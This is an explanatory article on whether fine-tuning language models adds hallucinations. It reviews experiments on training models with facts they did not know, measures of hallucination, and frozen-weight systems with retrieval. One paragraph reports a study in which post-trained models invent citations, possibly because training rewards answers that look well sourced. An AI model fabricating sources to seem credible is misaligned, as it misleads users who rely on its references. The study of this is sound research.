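# Does fine-tuning a language model introduce new hallucinations, and why do some systems use frozen models instead?

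## Fine-tuned models, frozen models and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities and store whatever the model retains of subjects such as history or chemistry. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, changing its weights to suit a task such as answering in a company's house style or sorting legal cases. A hallucination is a fluent, confident statement that is false or unsupported. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They asked three popular chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for, and each gave a different wrong answer.

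Experiments since 2024 have shown that fine-tuning can make a model give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. Some developers therefore freeze the model's weights and adapt the rest of the system instead. Whether this is better depends on how the model has already been trained and which errors count as hallucinations.

### From pre-training to a chat model

Most developers publish little about how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate copies of the weights for every stage of training Olmo 3 (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The smaller of its two Olmo 3 chat models, Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, has about 7 billion weights.

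Its pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, much of it from the web. At each position in the text, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually comes next more probable. Two shorter stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and the other on 50 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model can handle. The result is a base model, and nearly all of its factual knowledge comes from this training.

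*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that base models treat instructions as text to complete. Given a question, a base model may well produce a second question, because lists of questions are common on the web. Olmo's base model is a partial exception, since the team deliberately mixed some instruction data into the 100-billion-token stage. Base models also hallucinate before fine-tuning. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a stylised setting, that the hallucination rate after pre-training should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

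Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The training data are now pairs of a prompt *x* and a model answer *y*, and the procedure minimises

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where θ stands for the weights and yₜ for the answer's t-th token. This is the arithmetic of pre-training again, applied to examples of the wanted behaviour. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes the stage as eliciting and formatting abilities the model already has. That is a fair account of the aim, but the formula does not separate form from content: an answer that contains a fact pushes the weights towards stating that fact, whether or not pre-training ever fixed it there. Olmo's chat model went through this stage twice, first on worked-out reasoning and then on about 2.15 million prompts for direct answers and tool use. For some of the prompts the team replaced older answers with new ones from GPT-4.1, an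 OpenAI model. A small model that imitates a stronger one will probably meet facts it does not know, and unknown facts are the main suspect when tuning adds errors.

Preference training then uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better and one worse. In the older method, a separate reward model learns to predict which reply people prefer, and its scores guide the training. Olmo's developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. For many of their pairs, they paired a reply from a model with 32 billion weights with one from a model with 0.6 billion.

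In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies instead of copying example answers. A program or another model scores the replies, for instance by checking whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct, and training then makes high-scoring ones more likely.

The 7B chat model's scores changed unevenly across training stages. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, it went from 65.1% after SFT to 79.6% after DPO and 87.3% after reinforcement learning. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, it went from 16.5% to 20.7% and then down to 14.1%. PopQA accuracy is only the share of right answers, so the last drop doesn't establish a rise in hallucination. The model may have given more wrong answers, or it may have declined to answer more often.

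### Changing the weights or leaving them alone

A developer who wants a trained model to do a particular job can change its parameters, θ, or its input text, *x*.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), for example, the supervised fine-tuning stage updated all parameters of two base models, of 3 and 8 billion weights, in three passes over 4.4 million examples on eight data-centre GPUs. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer parameters. It leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a LoRA of rank 32 trains 4,096 × 32 entries in B and 32 × 4,096 in A, a total of 262,144, or 1.6% of the original number. People often describe W as "frozen" during LoRA training,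 and researchers also use the word for layers they hold fixed while tuning others. In both cases the model's behaviour comes from altered weights, so neither is a frozen model in the sense used here.

The other family of methods leaves θ unchanged. Prompting puts instructions, and sometimes a few worked examples, into the input. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages relevant to the question, and a program adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The prompts, the search, the memory and the code that checks the output or reruns the model together form a scaffold, or harness.

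A scaffold can greatly improve a model's factual accuracy without changing its weights. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo's chat model scored 3.3% on a sample from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, when it answered from its weights alone (closed-book question answering). With the same weights and access to search and browsing tools, it scored 79.2%. However, the developers had put more than 227,000 tool-use examples into the SFT data, so some of the model's search skill may come from fine-tuning.

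A system can also combine the two approaches. In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), one language model improved a system built on another, which sorted Chinese criminal cases into 191 charges. Rewriting the scaffold alone raised accuracy by 36.5 points to 50.0%, where progress stalled. LoRA training then raised it to 70.1%. These figures measure accuracy on the task, not how often either version made things up.

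"Frozen" means that the system's builder leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the model may already have been fine-tuned before the builder got it. Commercial chat models offered through their developer's interface have been through SFT, and usually preference training or reinforcement learning as well. Base models are available to download, but a builder who wants a working assistant rarely starts from one, so the choice is nearly always whether to tune an already tuned model further.

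A frozen model can still hallucinate because of tuning its developer did earlier. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve open models, some of them base models and some at later stages of training. Invented citations rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% after post-training. Naboulsi then changed only the prompt, keeping all weights fixed. Asking for citations sharply increased invented citations in the post-trained models but not in the base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Naboulsi suspects that training rewards answers that look well sourced, but concedes that ordinary instruction-following could explain the same figures. Whatever the cause, someone who builds on a post-trained model without changing its weights can trigger this behaviour by asking for citations in the prompt.

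### Four things that studies call hallucination

It is often hard to tell what a claim such as "reduces hallucinations by 40%" measures, a question raised in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025). *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that only 35% of recent papers on the subject define hallucination as confident incorrectness. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that differences in scores between benchmarks partly reflect different definitions of hallucination. Four measures matter most for fine-tuning.

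**Lost answers.** In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) define a hallucination as an incorrect answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. This loss is also called factual forgetting. To measure it, they question the model repeatedly before fine-tuning, select the facts it gets right every time, keep those facts out of the training data, and test them again afterwards. This measure isolates the effect of fine-tuning better than any other, but it excludes everything the model got wrong from the start, so a very inaccurate model scores perfectly if fine-tuning makes it no worse.

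**Unsupported claims in a long answer.** A biography may contain thirty statements, only some of them true, so researchers split such an answer into single claims, look for evidence on each, and report the share that the evidence supports. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stick to What You Know* for biographies of 500 people, using each person's Wikipedia page as the evidence. Under ordinary SFT, the evidence supported 36.0% of the model's claims. When they removed from the training answers whatever the base model could not recall, the share rose to 56.2%, but the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561 and refusals rose from 4 to 252. One popular score, FActScore, counts a refusal as a fully supported answer, and on that score the model rose from 34.1 to 76.4. Without the refusals, the second figure is roughly 52, so a good part of the increase comes from refusals.

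**An answer where abstention was right.** In this case, the model guesses when it should have declined to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA. Their accuracy was nearly the same, 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini. But gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead. Other tests ask about things that do not exist, so every substantive answer is a hallucination.

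Under one definition, a model hallucinates when it **contradicts a document supplied in the prompt**, whether or not its answer is true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document which states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If the model is asked where the document places the games and replies "Paris", the reply is true but counts as a hallucination. The paper also gives the reverse case, in which a model whose training data end in 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest games. That answer is out of date but agrees with the training data, so the paper does not count it as a hallucination, though many other researchers would. Checking answers against supplied documents matters most for RAG, whose purpose is to make the model follow those documents.

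These measures can move in opposite directions in the same model. Suppose a museum asks a chat model 100 questions about its collection, and the model answers 60 correctly and 40 wrongly, never declining to answer. The museum then fine-tunes the model on catalogue entries and examples of saying "I don't know", and asks the same questions again.

| | Right after tuning | Wrong after tuning | "I don't know" after tuning |
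|---|---|---|---|
| 60 questions answered correctly before | 48 | 9 | 3 |
| 40 questions answered wrongly before | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| All 100 questions | 58 | 19 | 23 |

Wrong answers have fallen from 40 to 19. On the 40 questions where the old model should have abstained, the new one gives only 10 wrong answers. By either count, tuning has cut hallucinations by more than half. But the new model also makes 9 new errors, on questions the old model answered correctly. Reporting accuracy alone would show a drop from 60% to 58%, but neither the fall in wrong answers nor the new errors.

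Fine-tuning raises two separate questions: whether it adds errors the starting model did not make, and whether the finished system makes fewer errors overall. Evidence on one does not settle the other. The first requires comparing the model's answers before and after tuning, question by question, as in the top row of the table. The second requires counting every wrong answer equally, wherever it came from, and the comparison has to include the system the museum could have built instead, with the original weights and the catalogue in the prompt. In the invented case, tuning did add errors. The table does not show whether the tuned system makes fewer errors overall, because nobody tested the alternative.

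## What controlled experiments show when a model is trained on facts it does not know

To test whether training on unfamiliar facts adds errors, an experimenter needs to know which facts were new to the model. The pre-training text can't settle this, because a model retains only part of it. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) identified the new facts by questioning the model many times before training it. Other researchers had already suspected that teaching a model unfamiliar facts makes it hallucinate. This experiment provided a way to measure the effect, and much of the later work reuses its method.

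The model was PaLM 2-S, the middle-sized of five versions of a Google base model. The facts came from EntityQuestions, a collection of questions generated from Wikidata, a public database. Wikidata stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, Paris, "located in" and France become the question "Where is Paris located?" with the answer "France". The team trained on 12 relations and reserved 7 others for a separate test. They also dropped questions with more than one correct answer and kept the people and places in the training questions out of the test questions.

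### Four degrees of knowing a fact

The sorting method is called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). Each prompt opened with four solved questions about the same relation to show the base model the expected format. The team made ten prompts for every question, each with different solved examples, because the choice of examples changes the model's answers. For each prompt they took one greedy answer, produced by choosing the most probable token at every step, and 16 sampled answers, which involve some randomness. This gave 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in all. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

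| Category | Definition | Example question and correct answer | Some of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The greedy answer is always correct | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes | Ernest Holmes every time |
| MaybeKnown | The greedy answer is sometimes correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda | Belmopan, Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | The greedy answer is never correct, but a sampled one sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist |
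| Unknown | No answer is ever correct | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas |

About a third of the training questions, 27,673 of 81,700, were Unknown. The share depended heavily on the relation. PaLM 2-S failed completely on 5% of the questions about which country a place is in, but on 53% of those about where a person was born.

These labels are estimates. A model might know a fact that it fails to produce in 170 attempts, and exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently. When the team checked 100 rejected answers by hand, 90 were wrong, and the other 10 were paraphrases or were more or less specific than the reference answer. The test results after fine-tuning are a better check. No model answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, so nearly all of those facts were probably unknown to the model.

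Gekhman and colleagues decided against using invented facts, although these would have avoided the guesswork about which facts the model had already learned. A training example stating that Barack Obama was born in London contradicts a fact the model has already learned, and overwriting a fact may have different effects from adding one.

### Changing the share of unknown facts

Every training dataset had 6,142 questions with answers, in the same mix of relations. Only the share of Unknown facts varied, from none to all. The team updated all the model's weights over 50 passes (epochs) through the data. By the end, which they call convergence, each model reproduced every training answer. They also recorded each model's results at early stopping, the pass after which it scored best on a separate set of development questions. Early stopping came after 5 to 10 passes.

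Accuracy on the test questions fell as the share of Unknown facts rose. This held for every length of training, but the drop was largest at convergence, where it reached about 14 percentage points.

Accuracy works fairly well as a measure of hallucination here, because nothing in the training data taught these models to decline, and the model trained on half Known and half Unknown facts answered every test question. (Known covers the first three SliCK categories.) The models get test questions about Unknown facts wrong whatever the training data, so a difference in accuracy between two models comes almost entirely from questions that the base model could answer at least sometimes. A drop in accuracy therefore mostly means that the model now misses questions it could answer before, but it does not show whether the facts are gone from the weights or the model fails to produce them.

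The models learned Known examples much faster than Unknown ones. For a Known fact, the base model already links the question to the answer and mainly has to learn to give it briefly and in the right form. One such adjustment helps with thousands of Known questions. Each Unknown fact requires a separate change, because learning where one person was born doesn't help the model learn where another was born. That is probably why the Unknown facts took so many more passes, though the experiment measured only the speed of learning, not its cause.

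With the size of the dataset fixed, more Unknown examples mean fewer Known ones, so the drop in accuracy could come from the missing Known examples. To test this, the researchers deleted the Unknown examples from each dataset and trained again on what was left. At early stopping, this made almost no difference. The models had learned most of the Known facts by then but few of the Unknown ones, so the Unknown examples did little harm. At convergence, the models trained on the complete datasets did worse than those trained on the filtered ones, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown facts. The filtered models lost very little accuracy between early stopping and the fiftieth pass, so long training alone does not explain the drop.

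But a filtered dataset is also smaller, so 50 passes through it involve fewer weight updates. Another experiment controlled for this by using 6,142 examples from a single category each time. The figures are percentages of correct answers, first at early stopping and then at convergence.

| Training examples | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
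| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

The overall scores look low because a third of the test questions are Unknown, and almost no training helps with those. The HighlyKnown column is more informative because PaLM 2-S answered these questions correctly under all ten prompts before fine-tuning. After 50 passes through only Unknown facts, it got 44% of the HighlyKnown questions wrong.

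Training on MaybeKnown facts raised accuracy on MaybeKnown questions by nearly ten points over training on HighlyKnown facts, and it protected other HighlyKnown facts almost as well. This surprised the researchers, since one would expect the facts a model knows best to make the safest training data. Apparently a model needs practice on facts it half knows to answer questions about them reliably. The natural mixture did just as well at early stopping, so it may be enough to include some MaybeKnown facts. These results argue against cleaning a dataset by keeping only the facts the model knows best.

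### Putting a number on the damage

Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a linear regression to the results from every pass of every dataset:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples fitted / all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples fitted / all examples)

The model has "fitted" an example once it gives the training answer. The two coefficients are close in size, so learning an Unknown fact lowers accuracy by roughly as much as learning a Known one raises it.

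In a dataset that is half Known and half Unknown, a model might early in training have fitted 90% of the Known examples and 10% of the Unknown ones. These are 0.45 and 0.05 of the whole dataset, so the formula gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4 = 39.8%. Once the model has fitted everything, both shares are 0.5 and accuracy falls to 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4%. Fitting the last tenth of the Known examples adds less than half a percentage point, while fitting the rest of the Unknown ones subtracts nearly four.

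Measured accuracy on the half-and-half dataset was 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% at convergence, both two to three points above the formula's figures. The measured drop of 4.2 points is similar to the formula's 3.4. The regression accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86), which is good for two variables but allows errors of this size in a single case. The regression is also weaker evidence of cause than the filtered comparison, because models fit Unknown facts late in training, when other things about them have changed too.

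As the models learned more Unknown facts, their accuracy also fell by up to 6 points on seven relations that were absent from the training data. These included who founded something, who wrote it and who owns it. The team had excluded five other relations as too close to the training ones, such as place of death, which is hard to separate from place of birth. In the regression for the seven test relations, the coefficients are 3.2 for Known and −3.0 for Unknown examples, with an R² of 0.95, so the half-and-half dataset would lose only about 1.2 points between the same two stages. So learning where an obscure place is located can make a model slightly worse at naming a company's founder. This could happen because the model picks up a habit of answering without knowledge or because the new facts disturb the old ones, and these results fit either explanation.

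### Other models and other ways of training

These results all came from one model. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models with a stricter choice of facts. They took 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts from four relations, including capitals and the languages of written works, and left out facts that fell between the two categories. They measured forgetting on other HighlyKnown facts that were held out of training.

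Qwen 2.5-1.5B learned the question-and-answer format in one or two passes, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it then learned the Unknown facts, held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points, to 78%, levelling off once it had learned most of them. When the same model trained on the known facts alone, held-out accuracy stayed stable and finished at about 96%. Two larger models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B, showed the same pattern with smaller losses. They finished at 85–86% with Unknown facts in the training data and at 95–97% without them.

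This experiment strongly supports the original finding and improves on the first experiment in one respect. The first experiment's test questions ranged from facts the model knew with certainty to facts it didn't know at all. Here, the model had answered every held-out question correctly under all 20 prompts tried before tuning, so a wrong answer afterwards is hard to attribute to chance.

Accuracy falls more on facts that are less firmly known. On held-out MaybeKnown questions, the smallest model's accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%, and the two larger models lost 18 to 19 points. Testing only a model's best-known facts will therefore underestimate the losses.

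WeaklyKnown facts behaved differently. Accuracy on them was about 15–17% before tuning and stayed near 14% when the training data included Unknown facts, but it dropped to 4–5% after training on HighlyKnown facts alone. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that such training adapts the model to recalling firmly stored facts and makes weakly stored ones harder to retrieve. PaLM 2-S had shown a smaller effect of the same kind. At early stopping, it answered 9% of WeaklyKnown questions correctly after training on HighlyKnown facts only, against 14% after training on the natural mixture. So leaving out unknown facts doesn't protect everything the model already knows. WeaklyKnown facts made up only about 5% of the questions in the four relations, and the model was unreliable on them before tuning, but they may be the ones that matter in an application that deals with obscure facts.

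Both experiments started from base models and, in their main runs, updated all the weights. Many developers instead train a small LoRA adapter on top of a finished chat model. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts. They sorted about 21,000 questions into three categories much like SliCK's, before and after training, and counted how many facts moved up or down a category. The model could learn almost all the new facts, including 98% of the largest set, but in nearly every run more facts moved down than up. Scores also declined on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that some people would answer wrongly.

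Adding known facts to the training data gave the best balance of gains and losses. With ten new facts alone, the score for downward moves was 0.245 and the score for upward moves was 0.021. With ten known facts added for each new one, the scores were 0.158 and 0.068. The known facts also slowed learning. When trained on 3,000 new facts at the same ratio, the model had learned only 48% of them after ten passes. Losses did not rise steadily with the number of new facts, since fifty caused smaller losses than ten. Because the test included the training questions, part of the upward movement in the larger runs is the model repeating answers it was trained on. The experiment shows that a small adapter does not guarantee against forgetting, but it is less useful for estimating how much forgetting to expect.

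### When every fact of one kind is unknown

In the PaLM 2-S experiments, the researchers spread Unknown facts evenly across the relations, so the training data included some familiar facts for each relation unless every fact in the dataset was Unknown. Real training data are often less even. For example, a company's chat model may have plenty of information about the company's cities and competitors but none about its part numbers.

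Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied this case with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They first further pre-trained the model on biographies of 2,000 of these people, rewording most of them many times, so that the model knew them. They then used half of these 2,000 people for known facts in fine-tuning and the other half for test questions. The remaining 1,000 people were new to the model. This design let the researchers control what the model had been exposed to instead of inferring it from the model's answers.

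In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B for three passes on four kinds of known facts, then repeated the training with all the facts of one kind replaced by unknown ones. When the birth years were unknown, accuracy on birth-year questions about the test people was 25.2%, compared with 54.9% for the model trained only on known facts. Accuracy on death years was only slightly lower, at 61.8% compared with 65.0%. Replacing each of the other three kinds of fact gave similar results, with accuracy on the replaced kind falling by half or more. On real questions from Wikidata, accuracy was 19.9% for the model trained only on known facts and between 14.3% and 17.9% for the four models trained with unknown facts.

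Another comparison varied the share of unknown facts within one kind of fact from 5% to 100%. Suppose a dataset has 100 birth-year questions and 20 of them become unknown. The experimenters either keep the other 80 in the training data or delete them, so that the model trains on only the 20 unknown birth years. The number of unknown facts is the same either way, but deleting the known ones did considerably more harm, even when the unknown facts were few. When the known facts stayed in, accuracy declined slowly until most facts of that kind were unknown, then fell steeply. A repeat with real facts from EntityQuestions gave similar results.

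The overall share of unknown facts in a dataset can therefore be misleading. If 5% of the facts are unknown to the model, they may do little harm when scattered across subjects but much more when they are all the dataset contains on one subject.

Some of the extra harm may reflect missing practice rather than damage. Dang and colleagues compare a model that trained on no known birth years, and so got no practice in recalling them, with a model that got plenty. Separating the two explanations would require a model trained on no birth-year questions at all. The lower scores on the Wikidata questions suggest that at least some of the harm is real, because none of the models trained on those questions.

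The presence of known facts may also affect how soon the damage appears. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models of about 44 million weights from scratch on invented biographies, then fine-tuned them on new people only. Performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred training steps, when the models had learned hardly anything about the new ones. The collapse was worse with more new people. Fine-tuning on people from the original training data did not cause this damage.

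This looks at odds with the experiments on PaLM 2-S and Qwen, in which accuracy on old facts fell as the models learned new ones. The most likely reason is that those training sets also contained known facts. Consistent with this, the model trained on the only PaLM 2-S dataset without known facts was already six points behind the one trained on the natural mixture at early stopping. But the models also differ in size by a factor of thirty or more, and Zucchet and colleagues measured the probability given to the right answer, which can change well before the answer does.

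### Training length, model size and short answers

Most developers make far fewer than fifty passes, and early stopping removed nearly all the harm in the original experiment. However, two of the later studies suggest that ordinary short training can still cause harm.

Dang and colleagues repeated their experiment with 1, 5 and 20 passes over the training data. On the kind of question whose training facts were all unknown, accuracy was 52%, 53% and 49% lower than the comparison model's in relative terms, so one pass did as much harm as twenty. Early stopping seems to help mainly when the training data also includes known facts of the same kind, which the model can learn first.

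Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, trained five LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 models, the largest with 70 billion weights, for only one pass over the data. They sorted EntityQuestions facts into five levels by how often the model completed them correctly. After training on 1,920 facts, LLaMA-3-8B averaged 45.5% accuracy if the facts were ones it never got right, 57.5% if it got them right between a quarter and half of the time, and 53.9% if it got them right more than three quarters of the time. The middle level did best, which agrees with the MaybeKnown result for PaLM 2-S. The 70-billion-weight LLaMA-3 model showed the same order, with 40.8%, 54.9% and 51.8%. On the questions this model had known best, its accuracy was 72% after training on unknown facts and 90% after training on well-known ones.

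Larger models are evidently not immune. The results of Dang and colleagues show no sign that size helps, as models with 8 and 32 billion weights lost 81% and 74% of their accuracy, respectively, on the affected kind of question after one pass. The smaller models were trained under different settings, so these figures can't establish that larger ones do worse. The newest model in any of these studies is Qwen3-8B, from 2025, and nobody has published a SliCK-style experiment on a model near the current frontier.

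One of the LLaMA results complicates the claim that training on known facts is harmless. Accuracy was highest after only 240 examples and tended to fall with more data, however well the model already knew the facts, although it fell fastest with unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues saw no decline with 8,000 known facts. Different measures may account for much of this disagreement. Ye and colleagues average over all five levels of knowledge with equal weight, so their score depends heavily on faintly known facts, which training on well-known facts seems to suppress. The held-out questions that stayed stable for Qwen, by contrast, were all HighlyKnown. Still, keeping new facts out of the training data does not guarantee that fine-tuning adds no errors.

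All these experiments test facts with short answers, mostly a name, a place or a date. Short answers can be scored reliably, and they let an experimenter label each training example as known or unknown. Most fine-tuning data contain longer answers that mix familiar facts, unfamiliar ones and sentences with no factual content. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that SliCK would need adapting for such text, because exact matching fails when two correct answers can differ in almost every word. They also excluded other tasks, such as summarising or writing code, from the training data because these could have introduced uncounted new facts.

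## Whether the effect appears in ordinary instruction and specialist training

Ordinary training answers mix known and unknown facts, so Becker and colleagues sorted the individual claims within each answer instead of whole examples. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, on data from Open Assistant 1, a crowdsourced collection of conversations.

Another model, gpt-5-mini, split each answer into claims and wrote five questions about every claim that required factual knowledge. The base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of the questions produced an answer confirming it and no more than two produced an answer contradicting it. By this test, 79% of the factual claims were known to the base model. The rest were unknown, although nobody had chosen these conversations for being unfamiliar.

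### What one unknown claim per answer does

The team then made three versions of the training set. Each used the same prompts and contained 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. One version kept only the known factual claims, one kept known and unknown claims in equal numbers, and one kept only the unknown claims. All three kept any content that required no factual knowledge. After fine-tuning, the team evaluated each model on its own test of 500 biographies and on descriptions of 500 varied subjects from the WildHalu test. About half of the WildHalu subjects have no Wikipedia page.

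| Known share of factual claims in training | Biography claims supported | Number of supported claims | Biographies refused | WildHalu claims supported | WildHalu refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 | 84.7% | 97 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 | 78.7% | 45 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 | 79.0% | 22 |

Training on answers that contain unknown claims clearly makes a difference, but the 50% and 0% models score nearly the same. In the short-question experiments, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the model learned more unknown facts. If the biography scores had also fallen linearly, the middle score would be about 45%.

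This is probably because the team kept as many claims from each answer as the target ratio allowed. For example, if an answer has five known claims and one unknown claim, the 100% version keeps the five known claims, the 50% version keeps one of each, and the 0% version keeps only the unknown one. Going from 50% to 0% therefore removes a known claim but adds no unknown one. The average lengths of the training answers (16.5, 13.8 and 12.6 claims) fit this explanation, and imply only about one unknown claim per answer in both the 50% and 0% versions. If so, the experiment mostly compares having no unknown claims with having about one per answer, and gives little evidence about the effect of a larger number.

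Refusals also complicate the comparison. The model trained only on known claims declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies, and its percentage of supported claims leaves out those people, who are likely to be obscure and the ones the other models make the most mistakes about. Suppose that 51.8% of the 50% model's claims were supported for the 286 people the first model did write about, and 22% for everyone else. The 50% model's overall score would then be 39.5%, as measured, even though it was just as accurate as the first model about the same people. The gap in refusals is smaller on WildHalu. For refusals to explain the difference there, only 32% of the 50% model's claims about the extra subjects could be supported, compared with 79% overall, so refusals probably don't account for the whole difference.

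An invented biography misleads readers whether the model has lost a fact or the habit of declining to answer. The percentages imply that the model trained on known claims made roughly 2,500 unsupported biography claims, compared with 6,500 for the 50% model and 5,700 for the 0% model. The model trained on known claims was more cautious, and it also made far fewer true claims than the other two.

More instruction data does not seem to solve the problem. When Becker and colleagues trained the same base model on Tülu 3, a much larger instruction dataset, the evidence supported 34.4% of its biography claims, slightly less than the 36.0% after ordinary training on Open Assistant. Alibaba's official chat version of the model reached 60.5% but refused to write 243 biographies. It went through further training stages on different data, so its score can't be attributed to any one of them.

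### The same model before and after instruction tuning

Becker and colleagues give no scores for the untuned base model. Their experiment shows that the content of the training answers matters, but it does not show whether instruction tuning made the model worse.

Kaplan and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5-1.5B before and after training it for five passes on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. A larger model picked out the examples that contained facts, and the researchers turned these facts into short questions. They set aside 1,000 questions for testing and measured accuracy on the 229 in the HighlyKnown category.

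The model answered 82.1% of these questions correctly before training. After each of the five passes, it scored 82.1%, 84.3%, 86.9%, 80.3% and 79.5%. Kaplan and colleagues report a loss of 7.4 percentage points, measured from the highest accuracy in any of their three training runs, which was the 86.9% after this run's third pass. Measured from the untuned model, the loss is only 2.6 points, or six questions out of 229.

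Measuring forgetting from the untuned model tends to understate it. That model has not been trained to answer in the required form, so it fails some questions whose answers it has stored. Early training corrects this, and the improvement can hide facts lost at the same time. The peak score tends to overstate forgetting when used as the baseline, because the highest of many slightly noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. A net change of six questions could easily be chance. The drop of 17 questions after the third pass is harder to attribute to chance, especially since the other two runs, which used methods meant to limit forgetting, finished at 85–86%.

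The experiment doesn't establish that unknown facts caused the drop, because it didn't test a version of Alpaca with those facts removed. The Open Assistant experiment includes that kind of comparison in its 100% row.

A developer could easily miss a loss of this kind. Kaplan and colleagues also tested how well the model followed instructions, using a larger model to compare its replies to 200 prompts with reference replies. The untuned model's replies won 39% of these comparisons, and those from the model after four passes won 50.5%. The researchers chose the fourth pass because it gave the best results on this measure, but by then accuracy on the factual questions had fallen from 86.9% to 80.3%.

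### Learning from a larger model's answers

When a small model is trained on a stronger model's answers, as Olmo partly was, those answers will probably include facts the small model has not learned. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested whether this mismatch leads to more wrong answers.

The researchers used two of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset. Each model first answered the training questions. The researchers labelled each question with the correct answer if the model got it right and with "I don't know" if it got it wrong. They then fine-tuned the 7B model on either its own labels or the 13B model's. With the 13B model's labels, the 7B model learns to answer some questions it could not answer itself. The table shows the results on 17,524 new questions.

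| Training labels | Passes | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the 7B model | 1 | 7,205 | 675 | 9,644 |
| From the 13B model | 1 | 8,390 | 1,168 | 7,966 |
| From the 7B model | 4 | 7,016 | 643 | 9,865 |
| From the 13B model | 4 | 7,887 | 2,150 | 7,487 |

Training the small model on the larger model's labels raised the number of wrong answers by 125% and the number of correct ones by 11%, averaged over runs of one to five passes. Wrong answers were rare to begin with, so these percentages make the results of some runs look worse than they were. The small model gave 1,185 more correct answers and 493 more wrong ones after one pass, but 871 more correct answers and 1,507 more wrong ones after four.

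The 13B model's labels also contained fewer "I don't know" examples, because it got more of the training questions right. The small model may have guessed more because it learned unfamiliar answers, or because it saw fewer examples of declining. Wee and Baghdadi could have separated these causes by removing "I don't know" examples from the small model's own labels until both sets of labels had the same proportion of them.

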